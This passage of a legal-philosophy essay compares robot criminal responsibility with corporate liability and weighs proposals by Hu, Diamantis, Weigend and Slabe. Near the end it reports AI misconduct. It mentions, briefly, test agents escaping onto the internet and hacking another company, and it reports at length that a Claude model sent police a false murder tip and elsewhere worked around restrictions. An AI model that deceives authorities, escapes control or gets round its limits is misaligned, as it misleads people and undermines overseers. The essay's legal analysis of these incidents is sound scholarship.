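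| | Group A: P | Group A: Q | Group A: P and Q | Group B: P | Group B: Q | Group B: P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Group | Yes | Yes | **Yes** | No | No | **No** |

In group A, two of the three members accept P and two accept Q, so the group accepts "P and Q" and closes the pipeline, although only one member accepts both. Group B rejects P and rejects Q, so it also rejects "P and Q". Yet in each group one member accepts "P and Q" and two reject it, so knowing what each member thinks of "P and Q" doesn't tell us what the group thinks of it. If group A voted directly on "P and Q", it would reject it by two to one, which would contradict its acceptance of P and of Q.

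A third question can widen the gap between the group's views and its members' views. If each of three members rejects a different one of three claims and accepts the other two, every claim passes by two votes to one. The group then accepts all three claims, though none of its members does.

Something similar could happen in a robot. If it learned from the majority label of three trainers on each question, it could reach a conclusion that no trainer held. But List doesn't think the case for robots needs a voting result. The table helps to show that a group is more than its members, even though its views depend entirely on their views taken together. An AI's states don't depend on people's current opinions in this way. An AI's designers influence it as parents influence a child, and parents aren't normally responsible for what their adult children do.

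It is fairly easy, then, to show that a robot's decision is distinct from its trainers' decisions. That alone doesn't make the robot responsible, as List recognises. A hurricane is also distinct from the people around it, and nobody blames it even when no human is responsible for the damage.

### Control at two levels

List and Pettit argue that a group can control what happens even though it acts through its members. They give the example of a flask of boiling water that cracks. One molecule caused the crack by striking the glass hard enough to break it. The water's temperature also explains the crack, because at boiling point some molecule was almost certain to break the glass. The two explanations are compatible. Similarly, an employee controls the act of shutting a valve, while the company may control whether somebody shuts it, by arranging its procedures so that if one employee doesn't,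 another will.

In a robot, the software's policy corresponds to the temperature, and the particular circuits and motors that carry it out correspond to the molecule. If the robot doctor would have withheld treatment whichever processor handled the calculation, its policy explains the outcome better than the processor does. This answers the objection that the robot controls nothing because electrical signals cause everything it does.

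The flask example shows that a higher-level cause can be real, but boiling water isn't responsible for breaking the glass, because an agent's control also requires sensitivity to reasons. The example can also weaken the case for holding the robot responsible. If a manufacturer trains ten thousand robot doctors in a way that makes it almost certain that one will let a patient like John die, the training resembles the water's temperature and the individual robot resembles the molecule that breaks the flask. List and Pettit's reasoning would then support blaming the manufacturer, whether or not the robot is also to blame.

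According to Giannini, Hu's own answer about control is that a smart robot has a certain kind of autonomy because it can apply the norms it learned to new situations. This shows that the trainers needn't have made, or even foreseen, the particular decision. But the autonomy is weak, since a tax program also applies its rules to people its programmers never met. The case for the robot's control would be stronger if it could notice that two of its norms conflicted, or that one had terrible results, and revise them.

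In *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do* (1983), Manuel Velasquez argued that an agent is morally responsible for an act only if it both formed the intention and carried it out through its own bodily movements. A company's employees make the movements, so he held that they, not the company, are responsible. Hu's robots may come closer than companies to meeting this condition, because the same machine selects an act and performs it. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) still object to defending robot responsibility by appeal to what they call the "supposed reality" of corporate responsibility.

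### Values that somebody engineered

Hakli and Mäkelä make a stronger version of the objection about origins. They grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers could give a robot every capacity a moral agent needs, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on its values. They still think the robot might not be responsible, because of how it got those capacities.

Their argument relies on a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Her equally talented colleague Beth values many other things more, for reasons she has worked out over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires brainwashers, who erase Beth's competing values and give her Ann's. Beth now works like Ann, enjoys it and endorses it whenever she reflects on it. The two women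 are alike in every relevant psychological respect, yet Mele thinks only Ann is autonomous. If he is right, autonomy depends partly on a person's history.

Robots differ from Beth because they have no earlier values for anyone to erase. Hakli and Mäkelä reply with another of Mele's cases, in which a devil creates an agent with its values already in place. Mele calls a value compelled if the agent can't get rid of it and didn't arrange to have it. The devil's creature has compelled values from the start, and Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot does too. Letting the robot learn from experience doesn't change this, because it needs a built-in objective, such as a reward function to maximise, before it will learn anything, and that objective then guides everything it learns.

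Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, conclude more firmly that products of engineering cannot have the autonomy that moral responsibility requires. They add that a robot can't be even partly responsible as a member of a team with humans.

Hakli and Mäkelä anticipate the reply that genes and upbringing shape people too. They say that the kind of influence matters, and that programming resembles brainwashing more than growing up. This is hard to maintain, though, because they accept Mele's view that a value can be compelled even if no agent put it there. Evolution gave most people a fear of pain and an attachment to their children. Few could get rid of either, and nobody arranged to have them. If compelled values at the root of an action undermine responsibility for it, a father who lies to the police to protect his son isn't responsible for lying.

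Hakli and Mäkelä could answer that people can revise most of their other values. They describe a mercenary, brought up by a tyrannical father to be a soldier, who comes to regret the killing and becomes a peace activist. But that answer makes the test whether an agent can revise its values, and some future robot might pass it. Their point about reward functions is also weaker than it looks. In reinforcement learning, a reward function typically scores what the system does during training, and the training process adjusts the system according to those scores. The finished system needn't use the reward function or aim for a high score, so engineers can't infer its values just from the objective they chose.

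Criminal courts rarely consider where a defendant's values came from. In 1976 a jury convicted Patty Hearst, a newspaper heiress, of robbing a bank with the group that had kidnapped her, although her lawyers argued that her captors had brainwashed her. President Carter later commuted her sentence and President Clinton pardoned her, which suggests that Mele's intuition about Beth has some force outside philosophy. An engineered history might justify leniency towards a robot whose makers deliberately built it to kill, but it is a poor reason to think that no robot could ever be responsible.

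### Responsibility without consciousness

The functional account allows companies and robots to be responsible because it doesn't require consciousness. List treats both intentional agency and moral agency as matters of what a system can do, which outsiders can study. Whether the system is conscious, in the sense that there is something it is like to be it, is a separate question, so a robot could meet all of List's conditions for responsibility without having any experiences. Laukyte (2017), in *Artificial agents among us*, also compares artificial agents with group agents and asks whether society should recognise similar rights for them.

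List assumes, for the sake of his argument, that moral agency, knowledge and control are enough for responsibility, so he doesn't prove that consciousness is unnecessary. Someone who thinks that culpability requires the capacity to feel guilt would reject that assumption, and would probably reject corporate culpability for the same reason. Hakli and Mäkelä report Robert Sparrow's objection that holding someone responsible requires at least the possibility of rewarding or punishing them, and that a robot can't suffer. Hu's definition of punishment doesn't require the robot to suffer, but it doesn't explain why a thing without experiences would deserve punishment.

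List thinks consciousness matters for a different question, whether an agent has moral importance of its own. He relies on a contested theory that ties consciousness to highly integrated information processing with a lot of internal feedback, as in a mammal's cortex. He therefore thinks that neither corporations nor the AI systems he was writing about are conscious, though he doesn't rule it out for future machines with brain-like designs. If he is right, Abbott and Sarch's point that punishing an AI isn't unfair to it holds for any unconscious robot. A conscious robot might have interests of its own, and the court would then have to consider how the sentence affected the robot as well as how it helped John's family.

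## Where critics say the comparison fails, and the alternative of convicting the company

In a footnote to "Robot Criminals", Hu concedes that a corporation, unlike her robots, can act only through human beings. An oil company can't drill until somebody starts the rig, while a smart robot can withhold a patient's treatment with no human present. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that because of this difference, we can't use theories of corporate responsibility to determine whether robots are responsible. The difference may also seem to help Hu's case, since a robot that acts by itself seems closer to a human defendant than a company does.

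### The people inside a company

Bhargava and Velasquez find that nearly all the reasons philosophers have given for and against blaming companies concern the people in them. Blaming a company may lead its shareholders to watch the board more closely. But punishing a company also hurts innocent employees and may let guilty ones escape blame, and Bhargava and Velasquez think it unjust to punish all the members for what some of them did. A robot has no employees or shareholders among its parts, and punishing the robot does not wrong those parts.

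Critics give the example of a racist programmer who writes a program for approving mortgages. The programmer later gives up his racist beliefs, but the program keeps producing the same racist pattern of decisions. By contrast, if everyone in a racist company gave up such beliefs, they would start removing its racist policies, and the company would change with them.

The contrast isn't so sharp. A lender's staff could sincerely reject racism and still apply a postcode rule that a racist predecessor wrote, because none of them knows why it is there. The lender also has to keep the mortgage program running, so its staff could remove the program as easily as the rule. The difference is that the rule, unlike the program, has no effect until a clerk applies it, and any clerk might notice the pattern and object.

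Bhargava and Velasquez also ask what punishing a robot would accomplish. When a court fines a company, the fine hurts people, usually the shareholders. Bhargava and Velasquez think that planting a virus in the software of a self-driving car that has killed someone would be about as productive as shooting arrows into the sky after a tornado.

But a fine hurts shareholders because it makes something they own worth less, and destroying a self-driving car would hurt its owner for the same reason. Punishing a robot can therefore hurt innocent people, although Bhargava and Velasquez deny this. It can also give owners and manufacturers a reason to take more care, as Hu expects. Bhargava and Velasquez accept that criticising a robot may lead its maker to redesign it, but they rightly point out that this is different from holding the robot morally responsible. A conviction could have useful effects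 on the owner even if the robot had done nothing to deserve it.

### Whether a company is ever to blame

Bhargava and Velasquez think that even if companies have beliefs and intentions of their own, they are almost never to blame for a particular act. If the employees who carried out the act are to blame, the company did what they made it do and could not refuse. Bhargava and Velasquez compare the company to someone whose brain an evil neuroscientist has altered so that they can't help committing a crime.

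Bhargava and Velasquez argue that a company isn't to blame just because no employee is, since a bad outcome doesn't come with a fixed amount of blame that somebody must bear. It also isn't enough that the company wanted the outcome. In one of their examples, a Mafia boss at a wedding plans to murder a man called Sollozo. Before he can do it, the toddler in his arms shoots Sollozo dead with a real gun that the toddler thinks is a toy. The boss didn't murder Sollozo, because his plan didn't cause the shot. A defender of corporate guilt likewise has to explain how the company's own intention led an employee to act.

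The defender also has to say what would excuse a company. If a foreign government's mole had caused BP's oil spill, BP surely wouldn't be to blame. A theory on which a company is to blame whenever no individual culprit is found can't explain why finding the mole should clear BP, since the discovery changes almost nothing about BP itself.

The problem of the Mafia boss does not arise for a robot, because the robot's own decision moves its arm. Bhargava and Velasquez therefore suggest that it may be easier to argue directly that robots are responsible than to argue first that companies are.

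Their neuroscientist example poses a problem for that suggestion, though. The neuroscientist alters a person's brain in advance, and the person then acts alone. This is much closer to what engineers do to a robot than to what employees do to a company, and Hakli and Mäkelä's worry about engineered values is nearly the same. If the comparison is a reason to excuse companies, it may well be a reason to excuse robots too.

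### How much of Hu's argument this reaches

Bhargava and Velasquez open by quoting writers, including Solum and Hallevy, who appeal to corporations in defending robot responsibility or punishment. They don't quote Hu there, and their argument applies to only some of what she says.

Critics accept that courts convict companies and that legislators could treat robots in the same way. But they add that legislators can treat anything as guilty, and that the law has in the past held pigs, dogs, beetles and snails responsible for crimes. A precedent that broad gives little support for convicting any particular kind of defendant.

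Hu's point about responsibility gaps also withstands the objection from Bhargava and Velasquez, who deny that a lack of guilty humans is a reason to find something else guilty. Hu blames the robot because she takes it to have done wrong already, not because no human is guilty. Whether she is entitled to assume the robot did wrong depends on her account of moral agency.

Her account of moral agency is more open to criticism. According to Giannini, Hu likens a robot's moral algorithm to French's corporate internal decision structure. If French's theory can't show that a company is to blame for what it did, the comparison doesn't help to show that a robot is. Hu could drop French and keep List and Pettit's conditions for responsibility, which apply to any agent, corporate or not. But she would then have to show directly that a robot understands a moral choice and controls what it does, and she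 could no longer tell doubters that they already accept something similar about companies.

### Objections from the side of punishment

Thomas Weigend, who wrote *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* with two others, returned to the comparison in 2024. He pointed out that a company, through its managers, can make free decisions, respond to the threat of punishment, compensate its victims and improve the way it operates. He thought present robots could do none of this, although people could retrain or reprogram them. Retribution would also require a robot to feel punished and to connect the punishment with what it had done.

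An insurance fund could pay a robot's victims, and a developer can probably retrain a model faster than a board can change a company's habits. But people outside the robot would do both, whereas managers act as the company when they compensate a victim or rewrite a policy. Weigend's requirement that the defendant feel punished is harder to use against robots alone, since a company can't feel anything either. He is consistent, because he doubts that moral blame makes sense for anything without a conscience and thinks corporate criminal liability owes more to pragmatism than to theory.

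Most recent writers on the legal status of AI also oppose making it a defendant. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) thinks that most legal systems could make an AI a legal person but that none should do so at present. Chesterman says the analogy with corporations "fails in crucial respects", because a company's decisions ultimately lead back to people, while an AI's actions may be opaque even to its creators. Those creators could also use the AI's legal status to avoid liability. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the damages, though the car may own nothing. Hu insists that manufacturers stay liable for their own crimes, which answers part of this worry but doesn't settle who pays the damages.

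*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites statutes in Idaho and Utah that forbid personhood for AI, so the law there would probably have to change before a prosecutor could charge a robot under Hu's scheme. Mukherjee and Chang would instead use an AI's behaviour as evidence about the people and firms behind it. They would treat its pursuit of a goal as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the care that someone took. A court would need much the same evidence to try a robot under Hu's scheme, but it would also have to decide whether the robot was culpable.

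Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers AI agents that commit crimes by hiring people online, some of whom don't know what they are taking part in. Krook counts twenty combinations of scenario and possible culprit and finds no liability in nine. That figure overstates the problem for anyone who doesn't want to convict machines, because the possible culprits include the AI agent itself, which Krook thinks cannot be prosecuted.

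Krook rejects punishing the agent partly because it is unclear what a court would punish. If the court bans one running copy, the user can start another. If it withdraws the whole model, it punishes copies that did nothing wrong. This isn't a problem for someone who regards AI as a product, since withdrawing a drug from sale isn't unfair to the individual packets. The objection is harder for Hu to dismiss, because if each copy can be guilty, each can presumably also be innocent.

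Krook would hold users, developers and the people the agents hire liable. Abbott and Sarch had also preferred modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people.

### Making the company the defendant

A company that runs an AI has managers and money, and courts already know how to convict companies. But respondeat superior and the identification doctrine both require a guilty human, so neither applies if an AI caused the harm and no employee was at fault.

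Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, would fix this by extending the rule about employees to algorithms. He argues in *Algorithms Acting Badly* that a company answers for its employees because it controls what they do and benefits from it, and that both reasons apply to its algorithms. In *Employed Algorithms*, he therefore counts an algorithm as an employee if the company has substantial control over it and derives substantial benefits from it. According to Weigend, control includes the power to design the algorithm, modify it, override its decisions or switch it off. Diamantis (2020) thinks requiring both control and benefit keeps the rule fair, because it spares a firm that never tried to benefit from the algorithm and a firm with too little control to fix it.

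Most serious crimes also require mens rea. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch* describes how Diamantis would attribute it to a company. Some philosophers think that a person's mind can extend beyond the brain to aids such as a card index or a calculator. Diamantis applies this idea to companies, so a court would sometimes treat a company as knowing what is on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide. The judge in the Bank of New England case let jurors add together what several employees knew, and Diamantis would in effect let them include what was on the bank's computers.

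Weigend agrees that the firm should have to control the robot and benefit from it, but he doesn't think this is enough for a conviction. An employee's guilt can pass to an employer, but a robot has no guilt to pass on, so convicting the firm for whatever its robot did would be punishment without fault. He would also require the firm to have been at least negligent in designing, programming or supervising the robot, for instance by letting it keep learning without checking the results. He would require proof, too, that proper care could have prevented the harm. The firm's position is similar to that of a dog's owner, who can't predict everything the dog will do but can train and watch it.

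In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) proposes that the prosecutor should have to prove only that an AI system caused harm above a statutory threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed it. Using a system internally would count as deploying it. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe was writing in August 2026, a month after AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped onto the internet and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

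Slabe's proposal follows the British offence of failing to prevent fraud, except that prosecutors wouldn't have to show that anyone committed an underlying crime. Slabe sees this as an advantage over Diamantis's rule, under which prosecutors would have to fit an AI's conduct to the definition of an existing crime. Slabe also objects that a company's precautions wouldn't affect its guilt under Diamantis's rule.

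Reversing the burden of proof would require jurors to convict a company when they couldn't decide whether it had been careless. Slabe justifies this by arguing that the company holds the evidence, which is true of a developer with full records of its own tests. But Slabe opposes strict criminal liability partly because convicting careful companies would weaken the condemnation that a conviction expresses, and reversing the burden carries some of the same risk.

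### A false murder tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performed them. On a Philadelphia police site, the model filled in a form for tips about an unsolved killing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the site gave no description. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic had told the model not to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, enter personal data or send anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

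The tip went to spam and never reached an investigator. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) says Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September. The company told the police on 7 October, and the police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions no criminal charge.

Suppose that a statute made it a crime to give the police information one knows to be false, and that legislators had also adopted each of the proposals.

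| Proposal | Defendant | What someone would have to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the AI as an employee (Diamantis) | Anthropic | Control, benefit and knowledge that the tip was false | Proving knowledge from one tip |
| Convict only a firm at fault (Weigend) | Anthropic | Control, benefit, negligence and that proper care could have prevented the tip | Whether staff should have foreseen it |
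| Failure to prevent harm (Slabe) | Anthropic | Serious harm by a system it developed and deployed; Anthropic could then prove due care | The tip did little harm |
| Convict the robot (Hu) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | That it is a smart robot and knowingly lied | Establishing its real reasons |

Anthropic clearly controlled the model and presumably benefited from testing it. Knowledge would be harder to prove under Diamantis's rule. The model can't have seen anyone on a Philadelphia street, so its statement was false, but it may have been filling in the form with sample text, without representing the statement as a lie to real detectives. According to Slabe, Diamantis would infer a culpable mental state from a pattern of harmful conduct. One tip isn't a pattern, and in most of the other incidents Anthropic disclosed at the same time, Claude had worked around a restriction, which is a different fault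 from lying.

Under Weigend's approach, the trial would depend on Anthropic's instructions. A prosecutor could argue that anyone who sends a model to random live websites should expect it to find forms with real consequences. Anthropic could answer that it had forbidden the obvious dangers and that a false murder tip is "destructive" in any ordinary sense. The ten weeks Anthropic took to find the tip would matter less than the police complaint suggests, because the delay can't have caused a tip the model had already sent. It would mainly be evidence that nobody was watching while the test ran.

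Slabe's offence covers internal testing, but it probably wouldn't apply here. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of these cases as minimal, and what happened to the Philadelphia tip supports that. If detectives had read the tip and arrested someone because of it, Anthropic might have had to defend its precautions in court.

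Hu would let a prosecutor charge the model itself if it qualified as a smart robot. Nobody supervised each step, and whether to lie to the police about a murder is plainly a moral decision. As with other current agents, it is unclear whether the model can communicate its real reasons. The court would also have to decide whether the defendant was the copy that ran on 18 July or every copy of Haiku 4.5. The natural punishment would be to rewrite the moral algorithm, but according to Fortune, Anthropic was already changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

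Anthropic searched its logs and reported what it found without the threat of losing a convicted model, though a threat might have made it search sooner. The police criticized the people responsible for such systems, saying that "technology companies must take all appropriate steps" to stop the systems from submitting false information.

The proposals differ most if we change the facts. Suppose the tip had led to a wrongful arrest, the model had provably known that it was lying, and Anthropic had taken every reasonable precaution. Under Diamantis's rule, Anthropic would still be guilty. Weigend and Slabe would acquit it, and nobody would be guilty of the lie unless some individual was at fault. Hu could convict the model without convicting the company, but only if the model met her conditions for a smart robot.
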